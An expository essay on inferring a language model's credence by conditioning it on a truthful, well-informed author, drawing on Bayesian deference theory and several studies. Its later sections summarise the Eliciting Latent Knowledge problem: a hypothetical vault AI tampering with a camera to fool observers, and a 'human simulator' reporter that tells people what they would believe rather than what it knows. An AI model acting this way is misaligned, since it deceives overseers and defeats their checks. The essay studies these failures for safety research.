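# Reading a language model's credence from what a truthful expert would be predicted to say

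## What a language model predicts, and what a credence is

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. Researchers often treat the probability a model gives to a claim about the world as a sign of how confident the model is in that claim. But the model learned from text written by many kinds of people, so a sentence may be probable because it is true, or only because the kind of person who wrote the preceding text would write it next.

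### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe a language model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Developers find this function by trial and error. The network predicts a token in some text from the internet and receives a larger penalty the less probability it gave to the token that came next. An algorithm then adjusts each of the network's parameters, of which there may be hundreds of billions, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. To produce text, a program draws one token at random, weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. After "Who directed Fight Club?" the first draw might be "David"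 and the second "Fincher".

Training of this kind alone, often on trillions of words, produces a base model. A base model continues text plausibly, but *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) points out that it cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of good responses and then on responses that people have ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The result is a post-trained model, the kind used in ChatGPT.

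A network trained to predict tokens may be able to do other things too. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer from the training that it cannot. Knowledge helps a network predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that contains the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution, the rest of which a network that cannot multiply will predict badly. But understanding other people's errors helps just as much. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) imagines a text that starts to list the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Continuing it well depends on working out what else a person who believes this would believe, and facts about rutabagas don't help much with that.

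### Credence and calibration

A credence is a degree of confidence that a claim is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is 80% confident in a possibility and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. Under a common norm, credences in mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover every case should sum to 1.

Next-token probabilities satisfy that norm automatically, but over the wrong set of alternatives. "It rained" and "Rain fell" make the same claim, but probability is split between them because they are different strings of tokens. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines a model's credence over classes of answers that share a meaning, so that a paraphrase gets the same credence as the original.

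Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among the claims she holds at 80%, about 80% turn out true. On a quiz where half the statements are true, someone who has no idea which ones are true can still be perfectly calibrated by answering "50%" every time.

### The mixture of authors

Suppose we sort the people who might have written a text into kinds, and let *a* stand for any one of these kinds. The probability of a continuation is then a sum:

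$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{text} \mid a, \text{context})$$

The first factor, P(*a* | context), is the probability that an author of kind *a* is writing, given everything on the page so far. The second, P(text | *a*, context), is the probability that such an author would continue with this text. Multiplying the two for each kind of author and adding the products gives a mixture, which is an average of what the possible authors would write, weighted by how likely each kind of author is.

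In an invented example, the context is a web page with the question of whether a bowling ball and a leaf fall at the same rate in a vacuum chamber, and the next word will be "yes" or "no". Given this context, physicists have a weight of 0.2 and write "yes" 98% of the time, while everyone else has a weight of 0.8 and writes it 40% of the time. The mixture puts "yes" at 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.52. This number describes how the population would reply. No physicist is close to undecided, and the other writers may each be quite sure of their answer too. If a line on the page says that a physics professor will answer, and this raises the weight on physicists to 0.95, the probability of "yes" rises to about 0.95. Supplying context that changes which authors are probable is called conditioning. It doesn't change the network's parameters or whatever information about falling bodies they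 contain.

Several papers have used versions of this sum, with different hidden variables. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) used a hidden concept behind the text and treated the examples in a prompt as evidence about it. *PICLe* (2024) replaced the concepts with personas. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) used the author's whole state, including emotions, beliefs and goals.

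For human writing as a whole, the formula follows from the laws of probability, given only that every text has an author of some kind. Applying it to a trained network needs further support. Kang and colleagues argue that training drives the network's probabilities towards those of the text it learned from, and that the two coincide in an idealized limit, with representative data and training run to completion. They also give evidence that base models come fairly close. In dialogue from several sources, human replies were about as predictable to base models as the models' own output, but for the post-trained versions of the same models, human replies were markedly less predictable than their own output.

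None of this shows that a network arrives at its probabilities by keeping track of who is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes this as a further hypothesis, on the grounds that a speaker's traits persist from document to document, so inferring them would make the speaker's text easier to predict.

### An encyclopedia with incompatible authors

Andreas tested the hypothesis in a toy world with three types of author. A-type authors believe a set of propositions A, B-type authors believe a different set B, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Equal numbers of each type write an encyclopedia. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them. The network was a 512-dimensional LSTM, an older design than today's language models.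 The articles were not labeled by author type.

Suppose A and B are equally large and share no propositions, and that authors pick evenly from what they believe. Before the first proposition appears, an ideal predictor gives each type of author a weight of 1/3, so the chance that the proposition will come from A is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is 1/2. If it comes from A, the B-type author is ruled out, the weight on the A-type rises to 2/3, and the chance that the second proposition will also come from A rises to 5/6. After five propositions from A in a row, the weight on the A-type is 32/33.

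The trained network behaved much like this. When Andreas sampled articles from it, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author, close to the equal shares in the encyclopedia. One stray proposition is enough to turn an A-type article into an O-type one, which may explain the small surplus of O-type articles. He then examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. A simple linear classifier that read the activations at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy on articles it had not seen. If each token is a proposition, that is about the highest accuracy possible, because an O-type author will by chance draw the first five propositions from a single set once in 16 articles. Those articles, about 2% of the encyclopedia, cannot yet be distinguished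 from articles by an A-type or B-type author.

A classifier can find information in a network that the network never uses, so Andreas also intervened on the network's state. He set its starting state to the average of its states on A-type articles and generated text from there. Of the samples, 89% were A-type and the rest were O-type. This shows that the network's internal trace of the author helped determine the text it generated.

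Andreas thinks there is no good answer to whether this network as a whole believes the propositions in A. It contradicts itself from one sample to the next, and when authors with incompatible beliefs wrote the training text, he sees no reason to expect the whole model to encode a belief about any given proposition. He attributes beliefs instead to the authors the model simulates, each within its own document. Marks and colleagues take a similar view of present-day systems. They write that attributing beliefs to a language model is fraught, but that attributing them to a character in a story the model generates is perfectly sensible.

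The toy world shows only that a good predictor *need not* hold a belief of its own. It contains nothing besides what the authors in it assert, so no experiment could contradict the B-types, and a predictor gains nothing by working out which side is right. In real text, facts affect what many different writers say, as in the multiplication example, and a network might come to register them separately from anybody's opinion. Real networks' inferences about authors are also less clean. The closest natural case that Andreas reviews is an earlier network trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single neuron in it predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and forcing that neuron high or low controlled the tone of the generated reviews. This covers only a small part of a reviewer's state of mind, and Andreas warns that the evidence from real models is all similarly narrow.

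Post-training is meant to give a model one steady voice, but accounts differ on how far it does so. *The persona selection model* formally treats each training example as evidence about what the assistant character is like. The result is still a distribution over characters, which the context of a conversation can narrow further. Kang and colleagues think post-training goes further, making the author's personality largely independent of the context and leaving the model much less able to take on another. If they are right, conditioning on a chosen author is better suited to base models than to the chatbots most people use.

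### Measuring a model's credence

People who evaluate language models still routinely report the models' credences. Keeling and Street distinguish three techniques. The simplest is to ask the model. If the prompt is "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and the output is "75%", the researcher records a credence of 0.75. The second is to ask "Who directed Fight Club?" many times and count how often the model gives each answer. If it answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials, the researcher records a credence of about 0.95. The third requires no sampling. The researcher gives the model the statement, adds "True or False?", and records the probability of the token "True" as the credence.

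Keeling and Street use "credence" literally, to mean a mental state that helps explain what a system does. They find it plausible but unproven that language models have such states. Separately, they worry that even if the models do have credences, all three measurement techniques might fail to track them.

A model's reported number comes from a random draw, so another run may give a different number, and any one report is correct partly by luck. Counting answers over many trials evens out the luck, but the spread of answers depends on settings that the user chooses. One is the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At a low enough temperature, almost any model will look certain. Keeling and Street allow that the temperature used in training, with no tokens excluded from the draw, is a natural choice. But they see no positive reason to think that an answer's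 frequency at those settings reflects the model's confidence in it. The mixture formula suggests a rival reading, in which getting an answer in 40 of 100 trials may mean only that 40% of the writers who fit the context would give that answer.

Output probabilities attach to tokens, whereas credences attach to propositions, and Keeling and Street try several principles for deriving credences from token probabilities. The probability of "Yes" alone leaves out "sure" and "absolutely", so one might add up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens. Some probability still goes to irrelevant tokens (their examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke"), so one might divide that sum by the total for affirmative and negative tokens, which gives something close to the assent ratio. But this discards "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine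 a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence. Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can also change all of these numbers.

Newer evidence somewhat weakens this point. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a range of models on 500 cases in each of three domains, including screening patients for chronic kidney disease and identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role game. For each case, they gave the models 16 prompts about the same unknown fact, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then checked whether a single number per case, inferred from some of a model's answers, would predict the others. For highly capable models it did, ranking cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, one direct request for a probability recovered over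 90% of that predictive performance. A strong model's stated probability is therefore a good guide to its other outputs.

Passing the same test does not settle whose probability it is, because a model that consistently simulated one coherent person would also pass. Smolin and Wilder themselves ask whether the belief belongs to the model, to a persona or to a single run. In the two models they examined for this, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model had already written out. Good calibration would not settle the question either. Keeling and Street cite Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who observe that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. They also cite Amanda Askell and colleagues, who hold that imitating an honest expert's replies is not enough for honesty.

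The proposal examined here accepts that a language model imitates writers and tries to make use of this. It seems to have no canonical statement, and different writers have argued for different parts of it. Because the probability of a sentence averages over many authors, the proposal is to supply a context that puts nearly all the weight on one idealized author, truthful and well informed, and to take the answer the model predicts from that author as the model's own credence. Two views oppose it. The first is that the procedure recovers the belief of a simulated human, however expert, and will miss anything the model has picked up that no such human would believe. Research on getting models to report what they know calls a model that acts this way a "human simulator". The second is that prompting is the wrong tool, because how the model predicts a truthful author would answer depends on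 its training text. On this view, developers should instead train the model directly, judging its answers by whether they are true.

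## The case for reading credence from a reliable author's predicted answer

People write false sentences for many reasons, such as joking, writing fiction, repeating misconceptions, or trying to deceive. A base model has to predict all of this text, so it gives some probability to falsehoods even when the network contains enough information to identify them as false. If the context makes a truthful, well-informed author likely, these reasons mostly no longer apply, and the model's predicted answer should depend mainly on what it has learned about the subject.

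### The assent ratio

Any such method needs a rule for turning a predicted answer into a credence. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define the assent ratio. For any claim p, they give the model the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that express assent, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more". The total is as(p), and the dissenting replies give ds(p) in the same way. Replies that evade the question are left out, and the credence is the ratio:

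$$\text{cr}(p) = \frac{\text{as}(p)}{\text{as}(p) + \text{ds}(p)}$$

If assenting replies have a total probability of 0.3, dissenting replies 0.1 and all other replies 0.6, the credence is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. A shortcut, which Hofweber and colleagues call the Yes-No approximation, is to count only "yes" and "no". They leave it to experiment to determine how closely this approximates the full calculation for a given model.

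The ratio contains no term for who is answering. Hofweber and colleagues intend it for models that have beliefs. They argue that base models generally do not, since training on text alone aims at matching the text and not at truth. They also restrict the ratio to "revealed belief", the belief shown in answers to questions. The ratio would measure the wrong thing in a model that could lie. It has a more basic problem in a base model, where the "yes" and the "no" may come from different people.

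The proposal puts an idealized author into every term. If $a^*$ is a truthful and well-informed author and $q$ is the question whether p, the credence becomes

$$\text{cr}_{a^*}(p) = \frac{P(\text{assent} \mid a^*, q)}{P(\text{assent} \mid a^*, q) + P(\text{dissent} \mid a^*, q)}$$

Fixing the author removes two distortions. The first is that people who answer bluntly count for more than people who don't. If experts reply "it depends" half the time and everyone else always says "yes" or "no", the original ratio gives each expert half the weight of anyone else.

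The other distortion, which Hofweber and colleagues observe, is that a base model trained on inconsistent text may have a credence above 0.5 both in a claim and in its negation. This can happen when the wording of a question changes who is likely to be answering. "Is it the case that astronauts landed on the moon?" and "Is it the case that nobody has ever landed on the moon?" probably turn up on different websites, and each may get a "yes" from the people who post there. A single consistent author would say "yes" to at most one of them.

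### A worked example

Suppose the claim is that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and three kinds of author might respond to it. The figures in this example are invented.

| Kind of author | Share of authors | Says "yes" | Probability of the prompt | Share after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 2% | 0.9 | 71% |
| Ordinary writers | 70% | 60% | 0.1 | 27% |
| Jokers | 10% | 50% | 0.05 | 2% |

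With no prompt, the probability of "yes" is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.47. Someone who took this for the model's credence would conclude that the model is undecided about lightning.

A prompt might add a line announcing that an atmospheric physicist will answer. The fourth column gives the probability that a text by each kind of author would contain this line. Only the ratios between these probabilities matter, so dividing them all by a million would not change the result. Multiplying each kind's share by its probability in the fourth column gives 0.18, 0.07 and 0.005, and dividing each product by their total gives the new shares in the last column. The probability of "yes" falls to about 0.19.

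Experts alone would give 0.02, but the result with the prompt is still 0.19, even though experts now have 71% of the weight. Ordinary writers account for 0.16 of that, because they assert the misconception thirty times as often as experts do. If the prompt were ten times rarer among ordinary writers and jokers, the result would be about 0.04. A prompt can therefore make an expert the most likely author and still produce a number that mostly reflects other writers, so the proposal needs contexts that nearly exclude everyone but experts.

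### What conditioning keeps

Conditioning doesn't change the network's information about lightning, but it changes how much that information affects the predicted answer. This matters most for questions that nobody has answered in the training text, such as whether 347 × 28 is more than 9,700. Being able to multiply is of little use for predicting a joker's answer, but it is nearly all that matters for predicting a careful accountant's. A more reliable author's answers depend more on the facts and less on her personality. In the limit, if an author said "yes" to all true claims and no others, the probability that she says "yes" to a claim would be the probability that it is true, so predicting her answer would be the same task as judging the claim.

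This seems to me the best argument for the proposal, but no infallible author wrote any of the training text. A model would have to extrapolate from fallible writers to an infallible one. It might instead predict what a typical expert would say, mistakes included. If 90% of experts shared an error, conditioning on an expert author would raise the probability of the error to 0.9.

There is some evidence that mentioning truth in the context moves a model's probabilities in the right direction. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) compare the same claim's probability under two conditions, one describing factual statements and the other non-factual ones. They then use Bayes' rule to convert the ratio of the two probabilities into a credence. If true and false claims are equally common, a claim that is three times as probable under the factual condition gets a credence of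 0.75.

Some errors cancel in this comparison. A rare word makes a claim improbable under both conditions, so it has little effect on the ratio. Srey and colleagues prove that the calibration error is at most $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}/(2\sqrt{2})$, where σ is the spread of the errors in each log-probability and ρ is the correlation between the errors under the two conditions. The proof assumes that the errors have the same average and spread under both conditions, and that the starting proportion of true claims is right. If σ is 1, the bound is about 0.35 when the errors are uncorrelated and about 0.11 when their correlation is 0.9.

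They tested the method on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. They compared it with several others, including asking the model directly whether a statement is true and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False", which is close to the Yes-No approximation. Averaged over the languages, the gap between confidence and frequency was 0.115 with their method and 0.206 with the direct question. Both methods ranked statements about equally well, scoring a random true statement higher than a random false one about 69% of the time.

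Despite its gain in calibration, the contrast method had an average squared error of 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time. In Hindi and Thai, where its calibration was best, it ranked true statements above false ones only 58% and 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. So describing a statement as factual adds some information about truth to the model's probabilities, but not much in this form. The conditions also describe kinds of statement rather than kinds of author, so the experiment doesn't show how much a well-chosen author would add.

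### What a "yes" depends on

The method assumes that the predicted author says what she believes. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption with Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence may well be true, but asserting it is absurd because people who assert something imply that they believe it. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the words aloud from a worksheet.

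Answers from the 12 models tested mostly reflected this. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the reading-aloud context raised the models' acceptance of these sentences by an average of 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for ordinary coherent sentences. A model needs some distinction like this between sincere assertion and other uses of words to set jokes and fiction aside.

Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what a speaker could say in various situations. When the speaker's evidence supported a claim but she believed the opposite, the models' answers had her assert what she believed. The idealized author must therefore be truthful and also respond sensibly to her evidence, or her truthful answer will pass on a bad belief.

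The models did worse at the reverse task, inferring a speaker's situation from her sentence. When asked which situations she might be in, the models included some in which, by their own earlier answers, she would not have said it. Conditioning also depends on this kind of inference, because the model has to infer from the prompt what kind of person is writing. However, the models in this experiment were answering explicit questions about speakers, and a network may use different information when it predicts text.

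### Assertion probability and stated probability

A truthful "yes" doesn't show how sure the author is. Suppose an expert is 70% confident in a claim and has to answer "yes" or "no". She will say "yes" every time, so a model that predicts her perfectly will give "yes" a probability of 1 (the assertion probability). If she is instead asked how probable the claim is, the model will predict that she says 0.7 (her stated probability).

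The two also differ when the model cannot tell what experts think. Suppose it considers experts equally likely to give a claim a probability of 0.9 or 0.3. If forced to choose, they would say "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second, so the assertion probability is 0.5. The average of the stated probabilities is 0.6.

In general, if $x$ is the author's credence and she picks whichever answer she finds likelier, the two measures are

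$$\text{assertion probability} = P(x > 0.5), \qquad \text{mean stated probability} = \sum_x x \, P(x)$$

Forced answers thus show only which side of 0.5 her credence lies on. The results can be incoherent even when the author is coherent. For example, an expert might give each of three candidates in an election a one-in-three chance of winning. Asked about each in turn, she will say that the candidate won't win. All three therefore get an assertion probability of 0, although one of them must win and her stated probabilities add up to 1.

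The measures agree if experts are always certain, or if authors say "yes" with a probability exactly equal to their confidence. The first condition nearly holds for settled matters such as lightning, so the misconception example didn't need the distinction. For open questions, the proposal is much more plausible if it uses stated probabilities.

Using stated probabilities has two drawbacks. Hofweber and colleagues exclude replies such as "I am quite sure that p" from the set of assenting replies because they want to keep the strength of a model's belief separate from whether its expressions of confidence are appropriate. Researchers can then check one against the other. A stated probability is itself an expression of confidence, so a researcher who takes it as the credence loses this check and relies on the author to be truthful about how sure she is. Experts also put numbers on their opinions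 much less often than they give plain answers, so a model has less text to learn from when predicting what numbers they would give.

### Deferring to an expert

Philosophers have worked out when one person should adopt another's credence, and their results favour stated probabilities over forced answers. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, adapts a definition from Haim Gaifman's work of 1988. You treat a weather forecaster as an expert if, for any claim H about the weather,

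$$P(H \mid \text{her credence in } H \text{ is } x) = x$$

If you learn that the expert is 60% confident of rain, you become 60% confident too. If you don't know her credence, yours should equal your expectation of hers. For example, if you think she is equally likely to be at 0.9 or 0.3, your credence should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. This expectation is also the mean stated probability, provided she reports her credence truthfully. The definition gives you no reason to adopt the 0.5 that forced answers give.

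The best-known principle of this form is Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle of 1984, under which you should treat your future self as an expert. Elga thinks it fails when the future self has lost information or judgment. Someone who ate sushi this morning should be confident that he did, even if he knows he will have forgotten it in a year. Someone who expects to be drunk at midnight and sure that he can drive shouldn't share that confidence now.

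If an advisor lacks only information, Elga proposes treating her as a "guru", which means adopting the credence she would have if she knew what you know. Suppose you have secretly seeded the clouds, and a forecaster who doesn't know this puts the chance of rain at 5%. You would then adopt the credence she would have if you told her about the seeding.

The same correction applies when a language model has learned information in training that the simulated author would lack. Somebody would have to put that information into the context before the author answered. This is easy if the user knows the information, but if it exists only in the network's parameters, the user may have no idea what to write.

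Elga thinks that experts and gurus in this strict sense are rare. If you hear that your forecaster is confident of snow, you should believe her, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, you should conclude that she is crazy. Even a perfect advisor doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you might be wrong about who the good advisors are. The proposal avoids some of this problem by defining its author as ideal. But the model only predicts what that author would say, and an absurd answer is a reason to distrust the prediction.

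It is also safer to specify one author than to defer to several and average their answers. Suppose you would match Al's credence in rain if you learned only his, match Bert's if you learned only his, and take a weighted average if you learned both and they disagreed. *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* shows that no probability function meets all these conditions together. Averaging over what a single author might think, as in the example of 0.9 and 0.3, does not raise this problem.

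### Experts with doubts about themselves

Real experts are often unsure whether they deserve deference. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts modest and show in *Deference Done Better* that Elga's definition of an expert fails for them. Say you defer to the best forecaster in town, whoever that is, and she is only 70% sure that the best forecaster's opinions are the ones she holds. If you then suppose that they are, the definition requires you to be only 70% sure of it, when you should be certain of what you have supposed.

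A common repair, which Dorst and colleagues credit to Ned Hall and David Lewis among others, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that her opinions were the expert's. Dorst and colleagues argue that this principle is too weak. In their example, there are two possibilities, and the expert gives a credence of only 0.2 to whichever is true. But if she learned that her opinions were the expert's, she could work out which possibility was true and would become certain of it. Someone undecided between the two possibilities can therefore satisfy the repaired principle while knowing that the expert's actual opinions are misleading.

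Dorst and colleagues propose instead that you defer to an expert when, for any decision, you would rather use her opinions than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring that, when you learn the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least *t*, your own estimate be at least *t*.

Under this account, your credence need not equal your expectation of the expert's. Suppose your credence in a claim is 0.5, and the expert's will be 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. She is closer to the truth than you are in either case, so you should be glad to let her decide, even though your expectation of her credence is 0.55. Your expectation for the expert who always backs the wrong side is 0.5, which matches your own credence, but nobody should defer to her.

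So the proposal's averaging over an author's possible credences is guaranteed to give the right result only if she has no doubts about her own authority. If she does have doubts, the result may be somewhat off, as it is here by 0.05. One could stipulate that the idealized author has no such doubts, though few well-informed people are free of them.

### Whose credence the principles support

All of these principles apply to someone who already has credences. Elga's definition connects your credence in rain with your credences about what the forecaster thinks. A base model has something like credences about the forecaster, because it assigns probabilities to what a forecaster would write. The dispute is over whether it has a credence in rain at all. One could define its credence as the expected answer of the idealized author, and the equality would then hold trivially. But the theory of deference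 would no longer support the equality, because it explains why someone should bring one opinion into line with others without explaining why a prediction about an author should count as an opinion.

The principles fit the user of the model better. If she would defer to a truthful, well-informed author on some question, and she trusts the model's prediction of what that author would say, she has good reason to adopt the predicted number as her own credence, whether or not the model believes anything. Hofweber and colleagues similarly point out that a person can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although the snow has no knowledge of it.

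## The case that this recovers a simulated human's belief

People wrote most of the text that base models learn from, so a model conditioned on a truthful, well-informed author should predict what a good human expert would say, including mistakes that experts share. Where experts don't know the answer, the best prediction is a wrong guess or an admission of ignorance, even if the training text contained enough information to work the answer out.

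In a hypothetical example, two common medicines damage the liver when taken together, but no doctor has noticed. Thousands of web pages contain complaints of tiredness and abnormal blood tests from patients who take both. A model trained on those pages has learned the connection because it helps predict what such patients write next. If asked whether the combination is safe, a truthful, well-informed doctor would still say "yes", so a model that predicts her well gives that answer a probability near 1. Asking for her stated probability doesn't help, because she would say she is almost certain. Her answer is sincere and the model predicts it correctly, and a better model would predict it even more reliably.

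This objection has force only if models pick up information that the writers of their training text lack. Andreas's toy encyclopedia contained no such information. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that real text is different because what people write depends on what happens around them, so a model that tracked only the writer would predict badly. Hubinger and colleagues expect large models to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and more distant events more roughly.

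### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its main component is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault could carry out, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences for one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Most of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken it.

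To predict the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor must account for the tampering. If it treated the camera as working normally, it would predict an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues use the term "latent knowledge" for information like this, which a model uses in its predictions but doesn't report. To extract it, they consider adding a second output to the network, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

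They describe two reporters that training might produce. Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point in space, which records what is at that point, while a person thinks of the diamond's location as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The *direct translator* finds the point where the predictor places the diamond and converts it into the person's terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that conclusion.

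| What happens | What the camera shows | A person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | Diamond | Safe | Gone | Safe |

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use questions that people can answer with confidence, such as those about scenes in the first two rows. Both reporters answer all of these correctly, so the training data don't favor either one, and training produces whichever the algorithm happens to find first. Mistakes in the data favor the human simulator. If 1% of the training scenes belong in the third row and are labeled with a person's wrong answer, the direct translator is marked wrong on 1% of its training questions and the human simulator on none.

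Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help either. In an imagined dialogue in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe answers "Yes" when he asks whether it is now completely honest.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, include a strategy based on the first and third rows. Both rows have the same footage, so a human simulator must give the same answer in both. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers change with what is really happening. But reporters whose answers change with some other hidden fact, such as the temperature in the vault, might get the same reward.

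### Improving the observer

Christiano and colleagues try to defeat the human simulator by having a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the scene herself. She might exploit one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. If the observer doesn't think to check for that one, a reporter that simulates him will get the scene wrong. But a reporter could also simulate a more careful observer who checks all hundred. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss any attack that no person could have thought of.

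The next improvement is to let AI assistants teach people new science, so that the reporter could simulate a person who has learned it. This reporter would fail if the vault's AI exploited something people still didn't understand, such as an unknown physical effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. Assistants might in principle teach people everything the predictor has learned, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would always be feasible, because training a network to predict something can take much less computation than explaining it. Their example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train.

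Each improved observer is a better version of the proposal's idealized author, and the same problem returns each time. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* takes the idealization about as far as it can go, with a human who reasons perfectly from what she has observed:

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big)$$

Here *q* is the question, ω is everything she has observed, *s* is a possible history of the world, and O(*s*) is what she would have observed if *s* were the real history. She keeps only the histories that fit her observations and answers from the probabilities that remain. Suppose she thinks that one vault in 10,000 has lost its diamond to a thief who left no trace on camera. She sees footage of a diamond, can't interpret the list of actions, and puts the probability that the diamond is safe at about 0.9999. The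 predictor, which has worked out what the actions do, might put it at 0.01. Making her more honest or a better reasoner wouldn't close this gap, because she lacks the facts or concepts she would need to understand the actions.

The proposal starts from a worse position than the reporter in one respect. Training may or may not make the reporter a direct translator. A base model, however, is trained to predict what authors write, so simulating authors is the correct solution to its task, and the proposal has it simulate a particular author.

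Christiano and colleagues use a worst-case standard, rejecting a training strategy if they can describe one possible predictor, however unlikely, for which it fails. They therefore show that ordinary training doesn't guarantee a direct translator, but they don't estimate how often real networks would become human simulators. They also see ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalizing complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary grows as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. A predictor that works with atoms or fields needs a longer dictionary than one that works with solid objects, and at some point simulating a person becomes simpler.

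"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is more hopeful about penalizing reporters that do a lot of computation. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, and a direct translator can reuse that result, while a human simulator has to infer what is in the scene again as a person would. The penalty would work only if the training questions were hard enough that reusing the result saved a significant amount of computation, and the report leaves open whether anyone could construct such questions.

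### Asking what an investigation would find

The medicines example suggests a partial solution. Instead of asking the model to predict a doctor's present opinion, the user could ask it to predict the results of a large clinical trial of the medicines. The trial's researchers would know something that no doctor knows now, and predicting what they report requires estimating what the medicines do to the liver. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same technique in general terms. A user can supply text in which a researcher starts a project, then ask for text from a year later, so that the model has to predict what happened in between.

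This works only if the model is predicting the actual result. It might instead predict what someone today would write if they were inventing a trial report. Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, tended to write as if it were still the present even when told not to. It also often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The researchers suggest training models on text in chronological order, so that predicting later text from earlier text is the normal task, or labelling all training text with its date and web address.

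Even a model that made real predictions about trials would not help with questions that no human investigation could settle. To answer those, the idealized author would have to know more than any human.

### A speaker who knows more than any human

In 2022, Collin Burns, who had just led a study that looked for truth in a model's internal activations, guessed that the language models of the time represented roughly "what a human would say is true" and nothing beyond it. He expected this to change as models improved. A model that learned to predict news articles from their publication dates might eventually predict future news very well. It would then have a better picture of the world than any person, but nobody would know how to recover its beliefs.

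Burns starts with a hypothetical prompt containing many questions too hard for any human, each followed by its correct answer. If the model has the information to answer another such question, he expects it to answer correctly, because a good predictor given a run of correct answers should predict another.

The mixture formula shows why this might work. Suppose that before reading the prompt, the model gives odds of one to a million (an invented figure) that the author is a truthful superhuman speaker rather than a human expert. If human experts can only guess at the yes-or-no questions, they are right half the time, so each correct answer doubles the odds in favour of the superhuman speaker. After 20 correct answers the odds are about even, and after 30 they are over 1,000 to 1.

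A user can't write down answers that nobody knows. They could use questions that researchers settled after the model's training text ends, but a human who had read the new results would also get all 30 right. The model should assign a much higher probability to such a human being the author than to a superhuman author. It would then predict the human's next answer, and she wouldn't know the answer to a question that nobody has settled.

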